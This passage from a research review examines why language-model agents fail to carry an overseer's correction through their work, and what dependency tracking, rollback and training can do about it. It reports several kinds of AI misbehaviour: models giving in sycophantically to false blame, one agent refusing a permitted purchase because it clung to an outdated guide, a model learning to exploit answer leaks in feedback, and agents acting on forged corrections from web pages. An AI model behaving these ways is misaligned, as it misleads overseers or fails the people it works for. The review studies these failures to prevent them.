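This explanation overlaps with the one about old text. Most of the effect came from changing the information passed from the answer to later words, and changing how much those words attended to the answer mattered less. So a model may keep relying on an old conclusion partly because the representation it stored with that conclusion still marks it as true.

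But no overseer corrected the models in these tests, and Yang and Jia deliberately left out reasoning models, which take back answers much more often. To apply the result to the event agent, someone would have to measure whether its internal state still represents "hall A suffices" as true after it accepts the new headcount. A model can also have the right information and not act on it. Dokme and Heck found that in 197 of the 687 cases where one model left a user's requirement out of a search, the model had registered the requirement and did not favor a wrong value for it.

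### How people respond to retractions

People also keep using information after someone has withdrawn it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Sources of the continued influence effect*, a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that flammable materials had been stored carelessly in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the retraction but still used the flammable materials to explain the fire. They did this less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson. According to later reviews, a retraction usually weakens the influence of false information but rarely removes it.

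This suggests that an overseer should say what is true as well as what is false. "The headcount is 260, not 200" gives the agent a replacement, while "the headcount is wrong" leaves a gap in the plan. This may matter for models too. In Dhanda's tests, Qwen3-1.7B handled edits that added support for a conclusion but failed on every edit that took support away.

No published study seems to have run Johnson and Seifert's experiment on a language model. Ding's meeting test is close, but every correction in it supplied a new day, so it can't show whether supplying a replacement helps. People and models may also keep old conclusions for different reasons. Psychologists disagree about whether people keep relying on false information because they fail to fit the retraction into their picture of the event or because they recall the false information more easily. People in these experiments usually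 answer from memory, whereas a model often has the exact text of both the false claim and the correction in front of it. An agent working from a summary that omits the correction is more like a person who has forgotten it.

### Which explanations have the most support?

Several of these causes can operate in the same failure, and nobody has tested all six on the same agent. Judged by how directly researchers have tested them and how well the tests resemble a mid-task correction, they rank as follows:

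1. Old conclusions stay in the context. Hiding, removing or replacing the old text made failures rarer in several kinds of test, including one with GPT-5.2.
2. The new work is too hard. This accounts best for the failures that remain after a model has accepted the correction, but few experiments have changed the difficulty and kept everything else the same.
3. The model doubts the correction. The best evidence comes from corrections inserted into a model's own reasoning, not from ordinary messages, and models vary a great deal.
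4. The model skips the corrected step. The test with a tool is convincing for edited forms, but it has less bearing on messages.
5. The model still holds the old claim internally. Changing the internal state clearly changes whether small models take back an answer, but researchers have yet to test this with an overseer's correction.
6. The correction was poor. Clearer feedback raises scores, but models often fail with good feedback too.

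## Can software record what depends on what?

An agent that receives a correction has to find everything it based on the mistake, and it often misses some. A program called a truth maintenance system could track this instead. It stores the reasons for each conclusion the agent draws, then looks up everything affected when a correction arrives. It applies foundations theories of belief by keeping a derived belief only while there is a reason for it.

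### Doyle's system

Jon Doyle's 1979 system runs alongside a separate program that does the reasoning. When that program draws a conclusion, it sends Doyle's system the conclusion and the beliefs it used. Doyle's system stores each belief as a node and each reason as a justification, then labels every node "in" or "out". A node is in if it currently has at least one valid justification and out if it has none, so a belief labeled out may still be true.

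A justification has two lists of nodes and is valid when every node on the first is in and every node on the second is out. The second list allows exceptions, so "hall A is available" can stay in as long as "hall A has closed" is out. A premise has a justification with two empty lists. That justification is always valid, so the premise stays in until someone removes it.

Here is the event plan for 200 people, leaving out the prices of the halls and buses:

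| Belief | Reasons | Label once 200 is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people will attend | premise | out |
| Catering costs $40 a head | premise | in |
| Hall A holds 220 | premise | in |
| A bus holds 50 | premise | in |
| Speaker travel costs $1,500 | premise | in |
| Catering will cost $8,000 | 200 attend, $40 a head | out |
| Hall A is big enough | 200 attend, hall A holds 220 | out |
| Four buses are enough | 200 attend, a bus holds 50 | out |
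| The total is $14,900 | the catering, hall, bus and travel lines | out |
| The agent has emailed hall A | premise | in |
| The booking with hall A should stand | hall A is big enough | out |

When the overseer withdraws the headcount, the system works in three steps:

1. It removes the justification for "200 people will attend" and labels that node out.
2. It follows the links forward and suspends the label of every node whose current support passes through the headcount.
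3. It looks for a valid justification for each suspended node, relying only on nodes it has already labeled. Nodes that have one come back in, and the rest go out.

Suspending all the labels first prevents circular support. Suppose the agent chose hall A because the buses go there, and sent the buses there because it chose hall A. If the system checked these beliefs one at a time, each would still have the other as a reason.

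The third step also restores conclusions that have another reason behind them. If the venue's manager had confirmed that hall A could hold the event whatever the turnout, this step would restore "hall A is big enough".

At this point there is no plan for 260. The reasoning program has to add the new headcount, calculate the catering and find hall B. If the overseer then wrote that 200 had been right, the system could restore the old conclusions without recalculating them, because it never deleted their nodes.

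Doyle's system can also trace links backwards. When the reasoning program reports a contradiction, the system finds the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. This is useful when an overseer writes "hall A won't be big enough" without saying why, although the system may withdraw the wrong assumption.

### Labeling beliefs with their assumptions

Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. "Hall A is big enough" might have two sets: {200 attend, hall A holds 220} and {the manager's confirmation}. The software treats a belief as holding if the current assumptions include everything in at least one of its sets.

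Switching the headcount from 200 to 260 therefore requires no relabeling, and an agent can keep plans for both while the overseer decides. The software discards any set that contradicts itself, such as one containing both headcounts. The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption, so twenty assumptions allow more than a million.

*BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) uses similar labels for decisions by a group of language-model agents. In one example, an executive cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. The plan to use paid advertising loses its support, but the case for regional partnerships survives because it has separate support. The software marks a claim as weakened when it loses some of its supporting sets, and as stale when it loses all of them.

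Following every link from a changed premise can cause over-revision. To avoid this, Manivannan's software rechecks each dependent and continues past it only if its status, support or content has changed. If attendance rises to 215, the software rechecks hall A, finds it still big enough and leaves unchanged anything that depends only on the choice of hall. On 600 generated graphs, this method found the same affected items as an exhaustive check while inspecting 14.59% of the nodes.

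Even when the software found the right items to repair, the agents didn't always reach a decision. In a trial with 12 invented cases, the software preserved everything it should have, but the agents reached a valid new decision in only six. They declined to decide in the other six because they hadn't received enough of the unchanged constraints. Similarly, an agent choosing a new hall needs to know the budget, even if it hasn't changed.

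### Dependency records for language-model agents

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to conversations. A language model classifies what each message does, such as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. Ordinary software then updates a map of what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands. To check a proposed reply, the software traces the claim in the reply back through what it depends on. If it reaches a claim that no longer stands, it flags the reply for another attempt or human review.

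Once someone has recorded what depends on what, finding everything affected by a mistake seems to be the easy part, provided the search follows every link. In 64 test cases with the correct links supplied, a search along every link from the withdrawn premise found exactly the right dependents in all 64, while a search that stopped after one link did so in 13. GPT-4o did nearly as well as the full search when it read the material as text. It was exactly right in all 64 cases when given a short extract, and in 61 when given a 51,000-token outline.

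GPT-4o also answered questions more accurately with the map. In ReviseQA, where the premises change seven times, it got all seven answers right in 16.1% of scenarios when it read the full text, 24.2% when a standard search tool retrieved the relevant statements, and 34.8% when the map supplied the premises that still held. In another test, later entries in a long list of facts replaced many earlier ones. On questions that required several facts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 13.0% with retrieval to 73.8% with the map.

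The gain was much smaller in long, open-ended conversations. Across five models, the average score on questions affected by a revised premise was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval, and the map didn't help on other questions. These experiments measured answer quality, not how often the check would stop an agent from sending a reply based on a withdrawn claim.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PACMI* that better answers don't necessarily come from better propagation of corrections. Their software manages an agent's long-term memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, it marks the old address as superseded, then follows links to memories based on that address, such as restaurant suggestions. It marks some of these as needing verification and others as useful only for questions about the past.

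The test had 300 questions about 100 small sets of memories. PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. When the researchers stopped PACMI from following links, it missed every dependent memory, but its errors rose only to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each case had six earlier memories, so the new evidence usually reached the model anyway. Removing a separate check for questions that assumed an outdated fact had a larger effect, raising errors on 100 such questions from 3 to 50.

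PACMI keeps the original text of outdated memories, which helps it answer questions about the past. It answered 100% of them correctly, compared with 42% for a system that had a model rewrite memories in place. An event agent should likewise keep a record that it once planned for 200, or it won't be able to explain why it booked hall A.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, use a dependency record for agents that research a question on the web and write a report. The record links sources and evidence to claims, plans and draft passages. For each claim, the software calculates

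belief = σ(b + S − C)

where S is the weight of the supporting evidence, C is the weight of the contradicting evidence, b is a starting value and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the belief falls below 0.5 and at least one contradicting item is strong and reliable enough, the software withdraws the agent's commitment to the claim. It marks the plans and drafts that depended on it as stale, but keeps findings that have independent support.

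The software also tries to prevent such mistakes by blocking commitments that a language model predicts would be hard to reverse. With GPT-4o as the research agent, reports on one test contained this share of the expected findings:

| | Expected findings in the report |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research agent | 16.2% |
| With rollback only | 17.8% |
| With blocking only | 19.0% |
| With both | 19.6% |

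Waiting before committing to a claim helped more than repairing the damage afterwards. For an event agent, this might mean confirming the headcount before emailing a hall. The contradictions in these experiments came from web searches or from evidence the researchers planted, so the results don't show how the agent would handle a correction from an overseer.

### Who finds the links?

The reasoning program in Doyle's system could report exactly which beliefs it had used. A language model may write only "hall A works" without listing the headcount as one of the reasons, so that dependency has to be inferred.

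*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits this task into two steps. Its software decides which memories an agent can still use when it rejoins a team after an absence. First, a language model proposes later events that might undermine an old memory, erring on the side of too many. A second check then decides whether each event really invalidates the memory. In one case, a user who used to be asleep by 10:30 p.m. took a late shift at a bookstore. The software linked the shift to the old sleep schedule, and the agent advised against promising to lock a gate at 10:15 every night.

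With a Qwen model, TRACE scored 52.3% on STALE test cases in which a change in one fact undermined another, compared with 30.0% for the best of five other methods. Its score fell by 25.8 points without the search for hidden dependencies. The search uses about 2.3 times as many tokens as the lighter methods. In a smaller comparison, CUPMem, the memory prototype from the STALE study, scored 80.6% to TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens.

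The systems get their links from different places, and few of the studies measured how accurate those links were:

| System | Source of the links | Evidence that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Continuation, by He and colleagues | A language model reads each message | Near-perfect on plainly stated facts, weaker in a realistic conversation |
| PACMI, by Wang and colleagues | The test's own annotations | None, because the test supplies them |
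| TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues | A language model proposes links and checks them | Indirect, from better answers |
| DeepRewind, by Abaskohi and colleagues | Built automatically during the research | Indirect, from better reports |
| *CohortFlow* | Software derives them from a structured specification | Three demonstrations with hand-checked specifications |

The contrast in the first row is large. On the list of replaceable facts, the map that GPT-4o built from raw text was almost identical to one built from the test's structured data. In a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers, four turns changed what the participants should believe or consider. The best model classified only two of the four exactly right, even with full definitions and the current state of the map. An overseer's corrections may fall somewhere between these two cases, since some are as clear as "260, not 200"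 and others as vague as "the venue might be a bit tight".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PACMI has information its competitors lack and that finding links in ordinary text is an unsolved problem. Their test also can't detect when a system revises too much along the links, because every memory linked to the outdated fact is supposed to change.

Xiong and colleagues say their method, TRACE, isn't guaranteed to find every hidden dependency. In one case, a user who had preferred familiar, predictable outings later described wandering through new neighborhoods without a plan. TRACE didn't link the two, so the old preference remained active. When the user asked about a six-hour tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, the agent still took it into account.

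An error in the record can lead to either stale conclusions or over-revision, depending on its type:

| Error in the event agent's record | Result when the headcount changes |
|---|---|
| The choice of hall A has no link to the headcount | Hall A stays, though it is too small |
| Speaker travel has a false link to the headcount | The agent needlessly redoes the travel plans |
| The manager's separate confirmation is missing | The agent drops hall A while it still has a good reason to keep it |
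| A false second reason supports hall A | Hall A stays, though its only real reason is gone |

A missing link may be worse than having no record, because an overseer who sees hall A marked as unaffected has less reason to check it. Longer chains are also more likely to have a missing link. If software records each link with 95% reliability and the errors are independent, it will follow a five-link chain to the end only 77% of the time. A false link near the start of a chain can make the agent needlessly redo everything after it.

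The agent could report what each step depends on as it works, but this may make it worse at the task. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), an agent that logged each step and its dependencies while solving grade-school math problems got 75.0% right, compared with 88.1% for the same model reasoning freely. Repairing the failed runs brought the score back to 88.1%, but the repair process used information about which answers were wrong, which nobody would have in advance in ordinary work.

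*CohortFlow* mostly avoids the problem by turning the request into a structured specification before doing the work. Software can then track which calculations use which requirements, much as a spreadsheet tracks which cells a formula uses. It reuses a finished step only if the step hasn't changed, its result is still available, and every earlier step that feeds into it can also be reused. For example, if a researcher widens the allowed gap between a high potassium reading and a medical procedure from 7 days to 14, the software keeps the lists of patients with each event and recalculates only which events fall close enough together.

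This approach suits the parts of a plan that software can calculate, such as catering and buses. It is harder to use for a conclusion like "hall A has the right atmosphere for a smaller group", which depends on the headcount in a way no formula expresses. A language model still has to interpret the correction, and it can get that wrong.

### Rolling back instead

Software doesn't need to record what depends on what if it can return to the moment before the mistake and have the agent redo everything that followed. Anything based on the false headcount must come after it, so cutting the context back to that point removes every stale conclusion, even those nobody recorded. The software must also restore files and saved notes, or they could reintroduce the mistake.

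The drawback is losing valid work, such as the speaker-travel quote. Redoing that work can also introduce differences, because a language model may not write the same thing twice.

A small example from Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, puts numbers on this tradeoff. One project may have a finished implementation, another may have a valid audit, and a joint release requires both. Each is equally likely to be in place, independently of the other. Then a notice invalidates any existing audit. A wrong decision about either project costs 1/4, and a wrong decision about the release costs 1/2. The expected losses are:

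- Keeping the old plan costs (1/2 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 1/2) = 1/4, because the agent may rely on the invalid audit and may wrongly approve the release.
- Resetting both projects costs 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, because half the time the agent repeats a finished implementation.
- Correcting only the audit and the release that depends on it costs nothing.

The last option is best in this example because the agent knows exactly what depends on the audit. If the agent might miss the release decision, that advantage would shrink, and a reset could be better.

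*CohortFlow* offers a direct comparison with real language. Across 126 corrections to requests for groups of patients, a model either updated the affected requirements or rewrote the whole specification:

| | Local update | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the requirements (F1) | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Average time, correction after completion | 17.1 s | 48.6 s |
| Average time, correction during the work | 38.8 s | 69.7 s |
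| Tokens per correction | 4,655 | 3,996 |
| Asked about an ambiguous correction | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

F1 combines the share of the model's requirements that were right with the share of the correct requirements that it found. Local updates were faster and about as accurate, but they used more tokens because the model had to read more. They were also worse at combining requirements with "and" and "or", scoring 85.7% versus 94.3% for the other method, though this comparison covered only 35 cases. The tests used a single model with 8 billion weights, so a stronger model might do better with either method.

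Zhai and colleagues compared rollback with a full restart, which scored about the same but discarded far more completed actions. Rollback used more tokens, 136,800 per run compared with 116,600. It helped when users narrowed the request, scoring 2.72 out of 5 compared with 1.92 for simply carrying on, but not when they added a requirement, where it scored 3.60 and carrying on scored 3.63.

Their method rolls back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly undone. They prove that this choice takes the least effort if only such actions can cause conflicts and going back further never reduces the effort. These assumptions fit a changed request better than a false premise. The event agent may have written "200 people, so hall A is big enough" long before it emailed the hall. Rolling back to just before the email would leave that sentence in the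 agent's context. Rolling back to where the headcount first appeared would remove the sentence but discard more work.

Software could also choose between repair and a restart for each correction. Manivannan proposes starting over when the overall goal has changed, when the recorded links seem unreliable or when the correction affects too much of the work. This makes sense, but the software would have to detect when its own record is incomplete.

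A rollback, like a restart, can remove the email to hall A from the agent's context, so the software has to keep a log of actions outside the context. Zhai and colleagues' method also reverses or compensates for every action after the rollback point, including valid ones. If the agent emailed hall A and then booked the speakers' flights, the method would cancel the flights too, possibly for a fee. A good dependency record would let the agent cancel the hall and keep the flights. The tests of Grounded Continuation, PACMI, TRACE and DeepRewind covered only claims, memories, plans and drafts, so they don't show whether these systems could identify which booking to cancel.

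## Can models be trained to carry a correction through without obeying every correction?

A dependency record can list everything based on a false headcount, but the agent still has to act on the list, and in most tasks nobody has made one. Developers could instead train the model to revise more of its work after a correction. Unlike a weight edit, which inserts a single fact, this training should change how the model handles corrections it has never seen. But it may also make the model more willing to accept wrong corrections.

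### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more probable relative to the other. Somov and colleagues had found that models often ignore edits to forms they have filled in, and used DPO to try to fix this. Each prompt contained an edited form, such as a chemistry rubric. The preferred answer followed the edited form, while the other, which they called "stubborn", kept the decision that the original material implied.

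Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(β [log (π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x)) − log (π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x))])

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the stubborn one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy. The bracket starts at 0 and grows as the model shifts toward y₁, which lowers the loss. Suppose the original model was four times as likely to give the stubborn answer as the preferred one, and the trained model is only twice as likely. The bracket is then log 2, or about 0.69. So the loss can fall while the model is still more likely to give the stubborn answer.

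These are the results for Qwen3-8B before and after training. Of the cases where the model's first answer matched its own form, the last column gives the share in which it also followed the edited form (the third column divided by the second).

| | Accuracy | Matched its own form | Matched both forms | Share that followed the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry rubric | 30% → 30% | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% | 83% → 85% |
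| Fact-checking | 63% → 92% | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% | 43% → 31% |
| Table query | 46% → 79% | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% | 68% → 79% |
| Program trace | 46% → 59% | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% | 55% → 62% |

Most of the rise from 52% to 73% on chemistry rubrics came from the model getting much better at giving a grade that matched its own rubric. When its grade did match, it was only slightly more likely than before to follow an edit.

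After training, fact-checking accuracy rose by 29 points, but the model became less likely to follow an edit to its checklist. This can happen because the model doesn't need the checklist to judge a claim. Qwen3-8B reached the right verdict 83% of the time without a checklist, compared with 63% when it had to fill one in first. Training may have strengthened this direct route from the evidence to the verdict. If the model also fills in the checklist correctly, the checklist and verdict will agree even though neither depends on the other. Editing the checklist then leaves the verdict the same, because the evidence hasn't changed. A developer who tracked only accuracy, or only whether answers matched the model's own checklists, would think the training had worked.

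An event agent could likewise get better at choosing halls from the original request while still ignoring changes to its notes.

Llama-3.1-8B's score for matching both forms rose only from 27% to 29% on chemistry rubrics, but from 22% to 34% on program traces, where it gained more than Qwen3-8B did. The program-trace result varied widely between training runs, mainly because the model sometimes failed to follow the output format.

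### Knowing that an instruction no longer applies

A model may also know about a change and still not act on it. In *StateWise*, Samarth Varshney and Ritu Yadav trained models on conversations in which a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Software could check every reply, so they needed no human graders.

They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to list which rules were in force and which had been withdrawn, and to reply accordingly. Then they had it generate new examples and trained it on the ones where both the list and the reply were right. On familiar kinds of rule, the model's list was exactly right for 92% of replies. But it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before.

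Adding DPO fixed this. In most of the pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule and the better one didn't. A third of the rule types in this test were new to the model:

| | Withdrawn rules still followed | Conversations with no errors | Instructions in a single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.0% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| Trained on good examples | 24.6% | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| With DPO added | 9.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% |
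| Halfway between the original and DPO weights | 15.2% | 41.3% | 70.6% |

Good examples alone seem to have taught the model to follow rules more strictly, including withdrawn ones. It also needed examples of that mistake marked as wrong. After training only on pairs about rules still in force, the model followed withdrawn rules even more often, 28.4% of the time.

The last column shows that the trained model became worse at following ordinary instructions. Averaging its weights with the original ones recovered most of that loss but removed the improvement on withdrawn rules.

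The researchers also gave the untrained model an accurate record of the rules. The model followed withdrawn rules 14.8% of the time when the record listed only the rules in force, and 38.0% of the time when it also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading. At least for a small model, software that tracks stale conclusions might work better if it keeps them out of the context instead of labeling them.

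However, little else depends on a withdrawn formatting rule. If a user no longer wants bullet points, the agent just leaves them out of its next reply. But an agent that stops using the old headcount still has to find the hall and the buses that depended on it.

### Correcting a few words at a time

DPO compares whole answers, so it doesn't identify where a long piece of reasoning went wrong. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, corrected the reasoning at the point of failure:

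1. The model receives a problem with an instruction about how to reason, such as to reason in Chinese, and writes its reasoning.
2. An editor finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces as few tokens as possible. Simple software handled some instructions, and GPT-5 handled the others.
3. The model continues from the corrected text. The editor then looks for the next violation, and they repeat this until the whole response complies.
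4. The researchers train the model to produce the replacement tokens.

In one example, the model began reasoning in English. The editor replaced tokens with Chinese ones until the model continued in Chinese by itself. The model then gave its final answer in Chinese when it should have been in English, so the editor corrected that too. On average, each replacement was less than two tokens long.

For each replacement, the loss is −log π(y* | s), where s is all the text up to the violation and y* is the replacement. On the text the model wrote between replacements, a separate penalty discourages its predictions from drifting from the original model's.

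These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| | Instructions of the trained types | New types of instruction | Olympiad math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's full responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Rewarding whole responses that comply | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits made once, before training | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| New edits made throughout training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

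Training on the complete edited responses reached only 40% on the trained types, far below training on just the replaced tokens. Making new edits throughout training gave the best results on the trained types, but the model did only half as well on new types as it did when trained on a fixed set of edits.

These scores measure whether a model follows instructions about its reasoning, not whether it revises conclusions after a premise changes. A further experiment came closer to testing this by training the model to draft a reply, check it against the user's requirements and fix any violation. The model learned to follow this procedure much better than it learned to find mistakes. It carried out the steps in 92% of responses, but flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 drafts that broke a requirement. Those revisions succeeded 62% of the time, so about one faulty draft in nine was corrected.

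An editor could in principle do the same for corrections. After the overseer writes "260, not 200", it would find the first line that still assumed 200, change a few words and let the agent continue. Yakovleva and colleagues leave correcting substantive reasoning errors to future work. They point to a related method, Intervention Training, which replaces the first wrong step in a failed solution and trains on the result. Intervention Training needs a reference solution to find that step, and somebody would have to write one for an event plan.

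### Practicing with users who change their minds

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. The tasks can be conversations in which a simulated user changes a request partway through.

In a small-scale test, Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for fewer than 50 steps on their conversations in which users reveal, correct and change math problems. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. Accuracy on these conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and accuracy on problems stated all at once rose from 94% to 95%. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model could get it by solving the last version of the problem from scratch.

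Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, included changes that the user considered and then rejected. In one conversation, a user buying four bags suggests two instead. If the user confirms the change, the answer falls from $300 to $150, and if the user decides against it, the answer stays at $300. These are the average scores of eight models on 414 tasks, with each task spread over several messages:

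| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No change suggested | 55.4% |
| User only clarifies a detail | 51.0% |
| User suggests a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| User suggests a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

Rejected changes did the most harm, although they left the task unchanged. Many of the new errors contained the rejected or replaced detail, which suggests that models treated a detail as current because someone had mentioned it.

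To train against this, the researchers made two copies of a model. The "teacher" gets the task in its final form, in one message, without the detail that no longer applies. The "student" gets the whole conversation and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's. Accuracy rose by an average of 10.81 points across four models and four kinds of task.

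This method suits the best-supported cause so far, that old conclusions stay in the context. A developer could train an event agent with a cluttered context to act as it would if given a clean brief for 260 people. But someone has to write the clean brief, and Chen and colleagues trained only on the final reply. The brief would also have to list past actions, because otherwise the agent would not know that it had already emailed hall A.

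In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained models on corrections of their mistakes. A teacher model commented on a student model's wrong answers. The two could be copies of the same model, because the teacher could see the solution. The student earned a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. After training on math, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard math test with feedback. It also got better at programming, puzzles and maze navigation. The untrained models tended to repeat their first answers, and the trained ones were more likely to change them.

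That broad transfer is encouraging, given how poorly PropMEND's training on particular relations carried over to new ones. But rewarding correct answers can also teach a model to take shortcuts. In preliminary experiments for *LANPO* (2025), feedback on a model's own attempts gave away the answers, and the model learned to exploit them instead of reasoning better. When Klissarov and colleagues checked for such leaks, their teacher seemed to reveal the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

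Most work on simulated users has had other aims. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents across a range of conversational tasks and found that practice with a weaker simulated user carried over to a stronger one. Some of its models did even better with real people, who tended to guide them. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), the simulated users of airline and retail services could change their minds, but their instructions described this as rare. An agent trained with these users would get little practice at revising its work.

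### Would this make models too obedient?

A model rewarded for accepting corrections but never for rejecting them may not learn to tell good corrections from bad ones. Somov and colleagues trained for answers that followed the edited form even when the original material supported a different answer. This teaches something like AGM's success postulate, which requires an agent to accept whatever it is told. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments, the teacher always had the solution, so a student would rarely have gained by resisting correction.

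Better propagation also makes a wrong correction more harmful. Suppose an overseer types 2,600 instead of 260, or a web page contains a forged message with that figure. An agent that ignores the message does no new harm. If it patches the figure locally, the budget will show catering for 2,600 people in a hall for 220, which someone may notice. But if it carries the correction through, it will cancel hall A and produce a consistent plan for a stadium.

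Mao and colleagues, and Huang and Zhang, found that some models already give in too easily, damaging correct work after false blame or abandoning right answers when challenged. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Ordinary training may contribute to it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained on human feedback were especially prone to validating users' opinions.

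*BeliefShift* tries to separate revision based on evidence from drift, in which an opinion changes without new evidence. It contains 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, values and products. Models had to estimate what the user believed after each conversation. One of its measures, the Evidence Sensitivity Index (ESI), is

ESI = (share of estimates that changed when there was new evidence) − (share that changed when there was none)

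An estimate counts as changed if it moves by more than a set amount. These are results for four of the seven models, when they could look up earlier conversations:

| | Tracking real changes (0 to 1) | Resisting drift (0 to 1) | ESI (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.61 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.74 | +0.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.81 | +0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.19 |

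Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a tradeoff between adapting and staying stable, but their results support this only weakly. Apart from GPT-4o, models that tracked real changes better generally also resisted drift better. The drift score is also hard to interpret because it compares the direction the model's estimate moved with the direction the user's beliefs moved, in conversations where those beliefs should hardly have moved. The models only estimated a user's beliefs, so the test can't show that they pushed anyone toward an opinion or gave in to pressure themselves.

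The ESI is still a useful idea for corrections. A version of it would score an agent by the share of good corrections it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. An agent that accepted every correction or none would score 0, so training that only made an agent more compliant would not raise its score. Myakala and colleagues suggest a training loss that rewards revision when there is evidence and penalizes it when there is none, but they did not train a model with it.

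A benchmark called MIRAGE tests whether agents can cope with bad advice while acting. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, gave agents a fixed goal and a guide to reaching it. They then put errors in the guide or changed the surroundings so that it no longer applied. Every task remained solvable. These are success rates for GPT-4.1 mini and for five people who tried a sample of the tasks:

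| Guide | Navigation: people | Navigation: model | Game: people | Game: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96% | 85% | 61% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 72% | 72% | 44% | 12% |
| No longer fits the surroundings | 78% | 65% | 78% | 42% |
| None | 44% | 30% | 33% | 16% |

In the game, the model did slightly worse with an incorrect guide than with no guide. In a cooking task, one agent needed corn, but the corn at the farm wasn't ripe. It found corn in the store but refused to buy it because of the guide's instruction to get it from the farm.

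Warning the agent that the guide might be wrong helped in one case and hurt in others, so a general warning can't replace the ability to find the error. Success rose from 48% to 60% when stored ingredients had gone missing. It fell from 65% to 58% with a correct cooking guide, because the agent second-guessed good advice, and from 22% to 16% when a navigation guide gave the wrong number of steps.

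The agents received the guides before the task began, so these results don't show how an agent would treat a bad correction halfway through. Fu and colleagues also didn't train any models, and they leave open whether a model trained only on good guidance would become more fragile when the guidance is bad, and whether practice with some kinds of error would help with others.

### Training for judgment as well as uptake

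Forged corrections are the easiest to deal with. The software around an agent can separate the overseer's messages from text that came from a web page or another tool. It could mark those messages in a way that other text can't imitate, and developers could reward the agent for accepting only corrections with that mark. But, like the note that Wu and colleagues added, the mark would confirm who sent a correction, not whether its figure is right. It could also make an overseer's typing error more harmful, since Ni found that a model was more likely to follow a wrong note attributed to an authority.

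To handle honest mistakes, a model would need practice with both good and bad corrections. Chen and colleagues came closest to this by training on accepted and rejected changes, but in their training the user says whether a change is accepted, while an agent facing a doubtful headcount has to judge that for itself.

It can do so only if something in the context helps to separate good corrections from bad ones, such as a registration list that shows 260 names. Let p be the probability that a correction is right, B the benefit of acting on a right one and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. If the only choices are to act or to ignore it, acting is better when

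pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C)

If acting on a right correction does as much good as acting on a wrong one does harm, the agent should act on any correction that is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is nine times the good, the correction has to be more than 90% likely to be right. When the training examples contain no clues about which corrections are right, the model can learn only how often they are right on average, so it would treat "260" and "2,600" alike.

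As a third option, the agent can comply and state its doubts. It could produce the full plan for 260, keep the old plan, and report that the registration list shows only 215 names. The overseer stays in control and learns about the conflict. The training experiments by Somov, Tack and Klissarov and their colleagues did not reward this. A developer using DPO could add pairs in which the better answer follows the correction and mentions the conflict, while the worse one follows it silently. To avoid teaching the agent to object every time, other pairs would have to favor the silent answer when there is no conflict.

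However, an agent can voice only the doubts it has, and the model that Yakovleva and colleagues trained to check its own drafts missed most of the violations. Complying first also doesn't work for steps that the agent can't undo. If it doubts the figure that led it to cancel hall A, it should ask before cancelling. The coding agents that Baumann and colleagues studied rarely asked.

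## How can one test whether a correction was carried through?

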